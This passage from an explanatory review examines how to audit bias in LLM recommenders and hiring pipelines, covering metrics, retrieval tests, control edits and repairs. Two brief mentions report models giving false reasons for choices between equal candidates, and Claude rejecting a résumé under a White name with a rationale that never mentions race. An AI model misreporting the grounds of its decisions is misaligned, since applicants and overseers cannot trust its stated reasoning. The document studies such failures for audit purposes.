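The researchers then tested whether a classifier could predict the user's group. They describe this as evidence that the models can infer sensitive attributes from names, but according to their formula, the classifier received the recommended items, not the name. High accuracy would therefore show that the lists differ between groups, but not that the model had inferred the user's sex or race.

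| Classifier's accuracy | Gender | Race | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news | 66.7% | 65.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2, news | 83.3% | 77.7% | 46.6% |
| ChatGPT, jobs | 55.2% | 64.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2, jobs | 91.6% | 66.6% | 53.3% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Always the largest group of names | 50.7% | 62.0% | 51.0% |

Xu and colleagues compared their results with random guessing. The last row gives a harder baseline, which is always answering with the largest group. It is calculated from the number of names in each group, assuming the test data had the same mix. Against this baseline, Llama 2's lists clearly revealed gender, but the best result for continent is only 2.3 percentage points above always answering "Europe", and most results for race are only slightly better than always answering "White".

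The researchers also trained two conventional recommenders, which learn from patterns of clicks. For news and gender, the two recommenders had U values of 0.104 and 0.016, compared with 0.203 for ChatGPT. This comparison is weak evidence because the researchers had to guess each user's sex from the articles the user had read.

Their remedy was to fine-tune Llama 2 on copies of the same record with different names but the same correct ranking, so that the name no longer helped predict the answer. A small ranking program chose which names to use, because copying every record with every name would have taken too much computation. U was 1.5% to 20.6% lower than with the fairest of four other remedies, and accuracy was 0.5% to 4.4% lower than with the most accurate one. For gender bias in the top five news stories, for example, U was 0.022 instead of 0.028, and accuracy (NDCG) was 0.596 instead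 of 0.611. The comparison did not include the untreated model, so it doesn't show how much of the original unfairness the fine-tuning removed.

### Equal accuracy with different lists

The definition requires identical lists, but the U-metric compares only their accuracy. Suppose a user clicked on one article about a local election. A model ranks that article first for both Emily and Jack, then adds four articles on health and art for Emily and four on business and sport for Jack. Both lists have an NDCG of 1, so U is 0, although they share only one of nine articles. U can also be high when the lists contain the same articles. If the election article comes first for Jack and second for Emily, with all else equal, U is 0.18.

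Something similar may have happened in Xu and colleagues' data. In one experiment on job rankings, NDCG was 0.500 with male names and 0.502 with female names, which gives a U of 0.001. But in their topic analysis, men and women received different kinds of jobs, although the two analyses may not have used the same models.

U has no direction either. In the news version of that experiment, NDCG was 0.460 without a name, 0.463 with male names and 0.659 with female names. The names therefore made the lists more accurate for "women" and hardly affected them for "men". A system that left "women" unchanged and made the lists less accurate for "men" by the same amount would have the same U. Auditors should report each group's score and the score without a cue. (A rise of 0.2 from a first name alone is large enough that it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.)

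An audit needs to measure fairness both between groups and between individuals. Group averages can hide effects on individuals that cancel out. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compared the two kinds of measure and found that no individual measure could reliably replace the group ones.

### Comparing the lists themselves

The simplest way to test the strict definition is to measure list overlap. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items in both together. Emily's and Jack's lists score 1/9, or 0.11. This ignores order, so an auditor also needs a measure such as *rank-biased overlap*, which compares the top item, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight:

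RBO@K = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, for d = 1 to K

A_d is the share of items the two lists have in common in their first d positions, and p controls how quickly the weight declines. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi et al., 2026) uses p = 0.9 and ten items (K = 10). With these values, two identical lists would score only 0.65, so an auditor should divide the result by 1 − p^K to make a perfect match equal 1.

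Lu and colleagues gave six open models a user's favourite films, books or games and one sentence about the user, such as "The user is a woman." They then changed that sentence and measured how far the ten recommendations shifted, where 0 means no change and 1 means the lists have nothing in common. Film lists shifted by an average of 0.45 when the user's gender changed and 0.71 when the user's race changed. For Mistral-7B, the shift for race was 0.98.

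They also measured how well the recommendations matched the genres that each user liked. Across the nine combinations of subject and attribute, the correlation between a model's match score and its list shift ranged from −0.77 to 0.60. These figures are imprecise because each combination had only six models, but they don't suggest that a good match indicates stable lists. Changes in the models' internal vectors correlated only weakly with changes in the lists, so they were not a reliable guide either.

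Overlap shows that a list changed, but not what replaced the missing items. Topic shares can show this. Andre and colleagues tested the *cold start*, when a new user has no history and the model knows only a stated attribute. They gave small open models a catalogue of 500 films, songs or universities and asked for 20. In Gemma 3 4B's lists, the share of action films was:

| User | Action films |
|---|---|
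| No attribute | 35.0% |
| "a boy" | 40.5% |
| "a male" | 32.0% |
| "a girl" | 14.8% |
| "a female" | 18.0% |

The results for "girl" and "female" differ from the neutral figure in the same direction, so one odd word is unlikely to have caused the result. "Boy" and "male" fall on opposite sides of the neutral figure, so the evidence that the model pushes action films towards men is much weaker than the evidence that it withholds them from women.

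A category's share of the recommendations needs to be compared with its share of the catalogue. Andre and colleagues found that 91.3% of the films Gemma 3 12B recommended to a user with no attribute were Western, compared with 22.0% for a Japanese user and 96.0% for an African user. If about 90% of the 500 films in the catalogue were Western, a random selection would give almost the same result as the first figure, which they interpret as a preference for Western content. The difference between the Japanese and African users is more informative, because both had the same catalogue.

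When the researchers added that the user was a fan of action films, the lists for many groups became more alike. Stating the user's taste may reduce a model's reliance on stereotypes, but a narrower request also leaves fewer suitable films, so the lists would overlap more anyway.

None of these measures shows whether the user is worse off. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, that changed lists may reflect legitimate preferences. They describe a second family of tests that compare how much each group benefits, though these depend on good estimates of what users want. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) separately reports list overlap after an attribute is added and how well the system serves each group when the prompt contains no attribute. The second measure can reveal a problem that swapping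 names would miss.

For job rankings, the auditor should also record the pay and seniority of the recommended posts, because two lists can have the same NDCG even if one contains worse jobs. The auditor can use exposure measures for the separate question of whether the employers or articles in the list receive enough attention.

### How much lists change anyway

A model can give the same user different lists on different runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Bellibatlu et al.) found that a clinical model chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, ranging from 2.2% to 17.9% depending on the decision. A list of ten items can change in many more ways than a single decision, so it is likely to vary more between identical runs.

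Names make it easy to set a baseline, because an auditor can replace one name with another from the same group. Suppose rerunning the prompt for Emily changes 25% of her list, replacing Emily with Alice changes 30%, and replacing Emily with Jack changes 42%. Only the 12-percentage-point difference between the two replacements is evidence of an effect of gender, and it should persist across many names. For stated labels, the auditor can compare the effect of replacing "female" with "woman" to that of replacing it with "male". *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) applies the same principle to free text by comparing variation within groups with variation between them.

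The U-metric needs a baseline too. It can't be negative, so noise always pushes it up. Two runs of the same prompt that scored 0.61 and 0.59 on NDCG would give a U of 0.01.

Lu and colleagues removed most of the randomness by having each model always choose the most probable next word. But a small change in wording can still change the first title, which then affects all the later ones, so their shift of 0.71 for race must be compared with the shift caused by a paraphrase, as with single decisions. Giving both versions the same random choices, as *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* does, doesn't remove this effect of wording either.

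Formatting errors can also look like bias. In Andre and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 sometimes listed the same song several times, which probably reduced the overlap between its lists. The researchers therefore used Gemma for most of their analysis.

The baseline for random change has to come from the system being audited. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical models, found that the decisions most prone to random change differed between models. It also found that a pattern seen after six reruns disappeared after ten, so a handful of reruns is not enough.

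### Inferred attributes and fairness instructions

*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested subtler cues on newer models than Xu and colleagues did. It used the same news and job collections, with 300 users from each, and three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). The prompt asked for five recommendations suitable for "this user", and the researchers replaced those words with a pronoun ("her", "him" or "them") or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". The roles are imperfect proxies for age, because a student and a senior citizen also have different needs, especially when looking for work.

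Rotar and colleagues compared each list with the one for "this user", then calculated how much the average similarity varied between groups, counting a small variation as fair. They point out a serious weakness in this method. For news, the variation between age groups was close to zero because every role produced a list with almost nothing in common with the neutral one. Someone who read only the fairness score would conclude that age made no difference, when it changed nearly the whole list. Even moderate similarity to the neutral list can mislead, because two groups can each share half of it and have no items in common with each other. Auditors should therefore also report the similarity scores and compare the groups' lists directly with each other.

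The researchers also tested three instructions that users could add without access to the model's inner workings. One described the model as an unbiased recommender, another told it to reflect on possible biases, and the third named the attribute to ignore. The largest improvement came from telling Llama to reflect on biases when recommending jobs to people in different age roles. The standard deviation of Jaccard similarity between the roles fell by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. But accuracy also fell by at least 8% for every role, a larger drop than the study's summary suggests. All three instructions increased the differences between pronouns in Gemma's job recommendations, raising the range of Jaccard similarity from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

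Naming the attribute in the instruction sometimes increased its effect on the recommendations. When the instruction named gender and the prompt said "her", the news lists contained many more stories about women's sport and women's achievements, while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. The researchers found this by counting gendered words and reading the recommendations.

Dialect is a harder cue to remove because it is part of the request. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) had models choose 20 restaurants from a list of 200, with the request written in American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English. Because every selection comes from the same 200 restaurants, an auditor can compare how much the selections overlap and what kinds of restaurant they contain. The requests need several wordings in each dialect, since "good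 places to eat" and "worth grabbin' a bite" may also suggest different kinds of meal.

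## Auditing systems that retrieve and rank people

When a job board ranks vacancies for Anna, an auditor tests whether her sex changes which ones she sees. When an employer uses a system to rank applicants, Anna is one of the people ranked, and her sex may affect whether a recruiter sees her application. The harm is easier to identify in this second case, because a lower place is worse for anyone who wants the job. But the audit is harder to carry out, since an application may pass through several models before a recruiter reads any of it.

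### One résumé in three stages

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job as a physiotherapist. One of them is Anna, whose résumé lists the women's rugby team. An *embedding retriever* turns the job advertisement and every résumé into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and keeps the 100 résumés whose vectors are closest to the advertisement's. A language model then ranks those 100, and a model summarises the top 20 for the recruiter, who may never open the originals. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed companies that use language models in hiring, then designed such a system and studied its retrieval and summary stages in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*.

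The retriever usually measures closeness by cosine similarity. For a résumé vector r and an advertisement vector d, both scaled to length 1, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

sim(r, d) = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₘdₘ

The system turns the whole résumé into one vector, so "female", "Anna" and "women's rugby" can each move it slightly towards or away from the advertisement's vector. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research that found words such as "cared" and "volunteered" more often in women's résumés, and "repaired" and "competed" more often in men's. An advertisement for a "competitive" salesperson may therefore lie closer to men's résumés even after the employer deletes the names.

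The model that reorders the 100 résumés can respond to a stated attribute or a proxy just as it does in a paired test. A small disadvantage from the first stage also carries over into the second if the model receives the résumés in the retriever's order and favours those listed first.

A summary can leave out a qualification, describe it less warmly, or turn a proxy into a stated attribute. For example, if the model guesses from the rugby team that the applicant is a woman and writes "she", the recruiter sees a direct cue that the employer had removed.

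### Selection rates and exposure

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who pass a stage. The *selection-rate ratio* divides that rate by the highest rate of any group. If the retriever keeps 60 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women, the rates are 6% and 4%, and the ratio for women is 0.67.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024), under which a higher ratio can still count against an employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if 4 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women are selected, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal.

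The ratio also depends on how selective the stage is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.67 when the rates are 6% and 4%, but 0.98 when they are 96% and 94%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that, in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with American employers, White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. That is a ratio of 0.67, from a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An auditor should report both rates, because neither the gap nor the ratio is enough alone.

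Small differences can add up along the pipeline. If women and men are equally qualified and women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole pipeline is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails it. Bias at an early stage can also make a later stage look fair. If the retriever keeps only the strongest women, they should do better than the remaining men at the next stage, so equal selection rates there may hide a second penalty.

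The rule's official status is in doubt. The commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but DLA Piper's *US federal* still advises employers to monitor adverse impact. Private lawsuits continue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao and colleagues report.

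A selection rate ignores the order within a list. *Exposure*, the attention an item can expect at its place, takes order into account. A common formula gives place i the same discount as NDCG:

exposure(i) = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

Suppose a model scores four applicants almost identically:

| Place | Score | Group | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3 | Men | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90.2 | Men | 0.63 |
| 3 | 90.1 | Women | 0.50 |
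| 4 | 90.0 | Women | 0.43 |

The men's mean exposure is 0.82 and the women's is 0.47, although only 0.3 points separate the first applicant from the last. The exposures would be the same if that gap were 30 points.

No order of these four people gives the two groups equal exposure. The closest order puts one group in places 1 and 4 and the other in places 2 and 3, which gives them mean exposures of 0.72 and 0.57. Exposure is therefore only meaningful as an average over many lists. The discount is an assumption about how recruiters read. The formula gives places 10 and 11 almost the same exposure (0.29 and 0.28), but a recruiter who opens exactly ten résumés never sees the eleventh. For that recruiter, the selection rate for the top ten is a better measure.

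In a real pool, part of either gap may come from qualifications, which Yu and colleagues tried to separate out in *PopResume*.

### What names did to retrieval

Wilson and Caliskan ran the best-known audit of résumé retrieval. They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. The first names suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, and the surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They then used three embedding models to score how closely the résumés matched the job descriptions. Résumés without names scored higher against jobs in their own occupation than against other jobs, so the scores at least partly reflected relevance to the job.

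For each model and occupation, the researchers took the closest 10% of résumés and used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often. That gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%.

When names were grouped by both race and gender, White men's names had an advantage over Black men's in all 27 tests, while White men's and White women's differed significantly in fewer than half. Black women's names had an advantage over Black men's in 66.7% of tests, and Black men's had the advantage in 14.8%. An auditor who tested only gender would have reported a general advantage for men and missed that Black men did worst.

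These percentages count significant tests and don't measure how large the advantage was. With enough résumés, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Seshadri and colleagues applied the same kind of test to four other retrievers, and on average it found a significant difference between groups for 3.7% of individual job posts. When they pooled the posts by occupation, the figure rose to 30.7%, which they attribute to the test's sensitivity to sample size. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates alongside the number of significant tests.

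The result for race also depends on how common the names are. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in the Dolma training texts, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they used White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

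The first result is closer to what applicants would experience, because Black applicants tend to have names that are rarer in American text. The second suggests that the retrievers were responding largely to rarity, which is itself a proxy for race. The matching is only approximate, since the list includes "May", "Hope" and "Virginia", and counts of these words include uses that aren't people's names. Still, quoting the 85% figure as a pure effect of race leaves out the second result.

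A name has more influence when a résumé contains less other text, but the direction of its effect can change. When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85%, and the whole increase favoured women. For race, the share of tests favouring White names fell to 63% and the share favouring Black names rose to 33%.

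All three retrievers derive from Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Gao and colleagues tested 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to call back applicants in 24,024 pairs that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5, the oldest, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

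The claim that bias has reversed between model generations is based on a single model from 2023. The study also tested yes-or-no decisions about one applicant at a time, so it doesn't show that newer embedding retrievers have changed in the same way. An employer that combines a recent chat model with an older retriever could still have the older bias at the retrieval stage.

### Why every ranking audit needs control edits

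A *control edit* changes a résumé in a way that should reveal nothing about the applicant's race or sex. It serves the same purpose as a paraphrase in a test of a single decision. Control edits are even more important for rankings, because a very small change in similarity can move a résumé past dozens of others.

Seshadri and colleagues used 525 synthetic résumés, 1,175 résumés from a public collection and 154 job posts. They measured *exclusion*, the share of résumés in the top n that fall out of it after an edit:

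exclusion = (top-n résumés that rank below n after the edit) / n

Changing the name to one associated with another race or gender pushed 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. On its own, this looks like overwhelming evidence of discrimination. But replacing a name with another from the *same* group, matched for how common it was, had a very similar effect. So did some edits that left the name alone. These are the average exclusion rates over the four retrievers and several list lengths:

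| Edit | Synthetic résumés | Public résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Name of another gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Name of another race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Line breaks replaced by spaces | 28.0% | 15.4% |

With one retriever, Mistral's mistral-embed, removing line breaks pushed out 73% of the résumés that had ranked in the top five. Adding ten random typos also changed the rankings, though generally less than the spacing change did. Most of the exclusion after a name change therefore comes from general instability, which an auditor without control edits would have mistaken for bias.

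Exclusion also starts with résumés that are already at the top, so any disturbance can only lower their rank. To find bias, an auditor has to compare opposite edits. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's excluded 63% of the top five résumés, while changing a woman's name to a man's excluded 28%. Random instability should affect both edits about equally, so this gap is good evidence that the retriever favoured men's names. The other three retrievers showed a gap in the opposite direction.

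Adding activities and awards associated with each group made the effect of race clearer. Compared with changing names alone, it raised exclusion by 16.4 percentage points when White cues became Black ones, but by 2.9 points when Black cues became White ones. The added text may also have differed in relevance to the jobs, which could explain part of this gap.

Another control is a résumé with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named and nameless résumés and found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person. A Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with no name. As with stated labels, comparing against an unmarked version is useful only if the test also includes a marked version for every group.

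Instability can harm people even when it isn't discrimination. An applicant can lose an interview because of a line break, and the employer may lose a good candidate. Formatting can also become a proxy for age if older applicants tend to use different templates. An auditor should therefore report the effect of the control edits as a separate finding.

### Separate ratings, direct comparisons and ties

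The model that reorders the shortlist can rate each applicant separately or compare applicants directly, and the choice can change the measured bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested this with the matched tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They received one tweet at a time in one condition and both versions together in the other.

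The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d:

d = (mean difference in ratings) / (standard deviation of the differences)

When the models rated the tweets separately, they already favoured standard English. The effect size d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for how articulate the text was, a medium effect, and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated the tweets side by side, the differences grew for most traits. DeepSeek-V3 changed the most, with d rising by 52% on average.

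The effect of naming the dialect also depended on the format. It reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B when the models rated tweets separately, but increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when they compared tweets side by side. An auditor who tested labels only on separate ratings might conclude that training had removed this bias, even though it would reappear in a tool that compares applicants.

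The increase may be smaller in real rankings, because real applicants differ in many ways, while the two tweets in a pair had the same meaning and differed almost only in dialect. Some other Llama models also showed no consistent increase when the dialect was unlabelled. The study does establish that separate ratings can't rule out bias in a system that ranks by comparison.

Forcing a model to choose between applicants can also turn a very weak preference into a large gap in selection rates. In Chen and Xiao's study, Sydney résumés revealed applicants' ethnic background, but this hardly affected their scores. Chen and Xiao also had nine models choose between résumés. When the models had to pick either an applicant with minority cues or one with Anglo cues, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, less than half of what the four-fifths rule requires. The disparity disappeared when the models could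 declare a tie. In a related test that allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time.

The ratio of 0.39 is so low partly because the test forces a choice between two people, which makes a slight but consistent preference look large. Every win for one person is a loss for the other. If the ratio simply divides one group's wins by the other's, 0.39 means that minority applicants won about 28% of the time and Anglo applicants 72%. By the same calculation, any group that wins less than 44.4% of its contests fails the four-fifths rule, because 44.4 / 55.6 = 0.8.

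The result also depends on which résumés are compared. Another forced-choice test paired each résumé with a version that lacked the section containing the ethnic cues. Résumés with cues for the five ethnic groups were chosen between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time, so the lowest rate was 93% of the highest. This comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, which the results of the earlier forced-choice test badly failed. A résumé whose extra section contained no ethnic cues was chosen slightly more often, at 64.8%, which suggests that the models partly favored longer résumés.

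Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious and blame the format, including a strong tendency to choose whichever résumé came first. That tendency can't explain the ratio if each pair appeared in both orders. And if an employer's tool forces a choice between near-equals, that choice affects applicants even if the model would have declared a tie when allowed to. A tool that allows ties still has to break them to fill a shortlist, and if it does so by the order in which the retriever delivered the résumés, the retriever's bias decides the outcome.

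The audit should copy the real tool's format, including its rule for ties. A second format is also worth testing, to see whether the employer could reduce the disparity by changing how the model compares people.

### Whether the better candidate wins

A screener that chose at random would treat every group alike but be useless, so Castleman and colleagues measured whether models prefer the better candidate as well as whether they favour a group. They started with 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. In each unequal pair, one candidate therefore had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

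*Criterion validity* is the share of these unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate. *Discriminant validity* is the share of equally qualified pairs in which it declines to choose. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined between equals | Chose the better candidate, real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% | 92% |
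| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% | 43% |

The two measures are only useful together, because a model that always declined to choose would score 100% for equal pairs and 0% for unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B looks fair in the second column, but it also declined to choose in many cases where one candidate was clearly better. Gemma had the opposite problem. It chose well when the candidates differed, but usually picked one even when they were equal. Some models gave false reasons for choices between equal candidates, such as "better formatting" when the résumés had much the same format.

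The task was hardest when the candidates differed by a single qualification, which is likely to be common near the cut-off for a shortlist. Across all the jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% of these pairs when Claude had written the résumés and 93% when Gemini had. GPT-4o mini was right in only 50% and 59%, respectively. For most models, nearly all the errors were failures to choose rather than choices of the worse candidate. Such errors do an applicant little harm if a person reviews the undecided cases, but the applicant can lose the job if the software treats "undecided" as a rejection. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

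When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they chose White men least often overall. The direction of this difference is the opposite of what Wilson and Caliskan found in their main experiment, but it matches Gao and colleagues' results for chat models. High criterion validity didn't guarantee equal treatment, since Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest validity but still chose the groups at unequal rates for some jobs. GPT-5's rates were almost equal.

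Castleman and colleagues test whether a model makes valid choices between pairs of candidates. Their definitions of validity cover only pairs in which the candidates are equal or one has everything the other has and more. In most pairs of real applicants, each has something the other lacks, such as a further degree or two more years of experience. The test has no right answer for these pairs, so a model could pass it while preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee a coherent ranking of a large pool, although Castleman and colleagues argue that a model with valid pairwise choices can produce one.

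An employer needs more evidence to justify a ranking than a pass mark. Under the EEOC guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test to screen people in or out may not justify using it to rank them, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. A study showing that a model reliably rejects unqualified applicants would support using it for screening, but would provide little evidence about whether the third-ranked applicant is better than the thirtieth.

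### Summaries and retrieval-augmented generation

An applicant who reaches the top 20 still depends on the summary of their résumé. Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise résumés that differed only in names, or in names and activities. They compared the summaries on five measures, including reading time, how positive the wording was and how favourably it portrayed the person. In a separate study, human resources staff compared summaries, and their preferences supported using these measures.

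Changing gender made almost no difference to any model's summaries. Changing race made a significant difference in an average of 17% of tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the worst model, and in none for Command-R. The summaries were therefore much more stable than the retrievers' rankings.

The researchers' figures do not support their suggestion that, in the worst case, a change of racial cues could exclude about 70% of candidates at retrieval and lead to less favourable summaries for 20% of those who remain. The 20% is the share of statistical tests that found a difference, not the share of candidates with a worse summary. The 70% includes the general instability that the control edits revealed. The researchers also tested the two stages separately, so nobody yet knows how the effects combine for one applicant.

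The same gap exists for *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a retriever finds relevant texts and a language model writes an answer from them. If a recruiter asks such a system which applicants have run a clinic and the retriever misses Anna's résumé, she can't appear in the answer, however fairly the language model treats the résumés it receives. The four retrievers that Seshadri and colleagues tested are popular in these systems, so their sensitivity to names and line breaks is a reasonable cause for concern. This evidence is indirect, though, because the study didn't measure what the final answers contained.

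These systems often split documents into short passages before retrieval. That could give a name more influence over the passage that contains it, as happened when Wilson and Caliskan shortened the résumés in their study. It could also separate the name from the work history. An auditor can check for these effects by changing the name in the stored documents, asking the same question again, and recording whether the retriever found each applicant's résumé, whether the answer mentioned the applicant, and how it described them. Control edits should go through the same steps.

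### Gender bias in document search

Exposure can also measure how a search engine represents groups in the texts it returns. For example, a search about depression or leadership may return passages that treat one sex as the normal case. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this called CWEx.

Earlier measures count gendered words, so they can miss a passage that concerns only a boy but mentions "his mother", because the male and female words balance out. Mousavian and colleagues had language models classify each passage as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. On 893 passages from a large search collection, the best model's labels agreed with people's better than word counting did (Cohen's kappa of 0.57 against 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The people often disagreed with each other, so the labels are far from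 exact.

CWEx combines the exposure of the three classes:

CWEx = α × E(neutral) − (1 − α) × |E(male) − E(female)|

E is a class's share of the total exposure in the list, using the same discount as before, and α sets how much neutral passages count. A higher score is better. The researchers compared BM25, a traditional word-matching method, with three neural rankers on 20 searches where biased results could reinforce gender norms. They reported the gap between male and female exposure separately.

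That separate gap is misleading. The scores for different values of α make it possible to work out the average gap within each search, and it is much larger:

| Ranker | CWEx (α = 0.5) | Published gap | Gap per search, from CWEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.294 | 0.054 | 0.170 |
| BERT | 0.371 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| MiniLM | 0.361 | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| TinyBERT | 0.346 | 0.071 | 0.119 |

The published figures probably average the gaps with their signs, so a search dominated by men cancels out one dominated by women. TinyBERT is the most biased of the four rankers by those figures, but BM25 is the most biased within individual searches. Users see the results of one search at a time, so the gap per search is closer to what they experience. With 20 searches, the smaller differences between rankers could easily be due to chance.

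## Which repairs work for which kind of bias

A repair that stops direct bias can leave proxy-mediated bias untouched, and an employer who retests only the stated attribute won't notice. The main repairs differ in which cues they reach and in how much access they require. (A model's *weights* are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

| Repair | Stated attributes | Proxies | What the employer needs |
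|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting labels | Removes them | No effect | Control of the input |
| Fairness instructions | Unreliable | Unreliable | Control of the prompt |
| Preference training | Changes some open stereotypes | Little effect on dialect bias so far | The weights and suitable training data |
| Adjusting a proxy feature | No effect | One field at a time | Separate data fields and people's group membership |
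| Editing activations | Large reduction in tests with names and pronouns | Large reduction for colleges, few other tests | The weights |

### Deleting labels

Deleting the attribute from the input is the surest repair for direct bias, because a model can't respond to information it never receives. Deletion does little harm in hiring, where sex and race are almost never relevant, but a medical chatbot may give worse advice without the patient's sex. An employer has to delete the attribute everywhere the model could find it, including photos, pronouns and a chatbot's stored memory.

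Deleting the label still leaves proxies in the text. It also removes the label that the original paired test changes, so the auditor has to test the remaining cues.

### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction to ignore race and gender is easy to add to a prompt, and it seemed to work in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked when the prompt included details of a real vacancy.

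One study used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of principles. Two explicitly warned against both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. With a basic prompt, four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates no more than about two percentage points apart.

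The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points, and some individual combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

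Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer chat models they tested also favoured Black candidates over White ones. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, and they also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The models never mentioned race or gender in their reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, calling the candidate's skills from government work transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, giving the candidate's government and military background as one reason.

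These results show that the instructions didn't prevent bias. The published averages all come from prompts that included an instruction, so they can't show whether the instructions reduced bias, had no effect or contributed to it. The error bars are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the four instructions were independent tests, although the same résumés appear in all of them.

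Deleting the names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one of broadly comparable standing in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another for a highly selective job at General Motors. College affiliation can also signal prestige or academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

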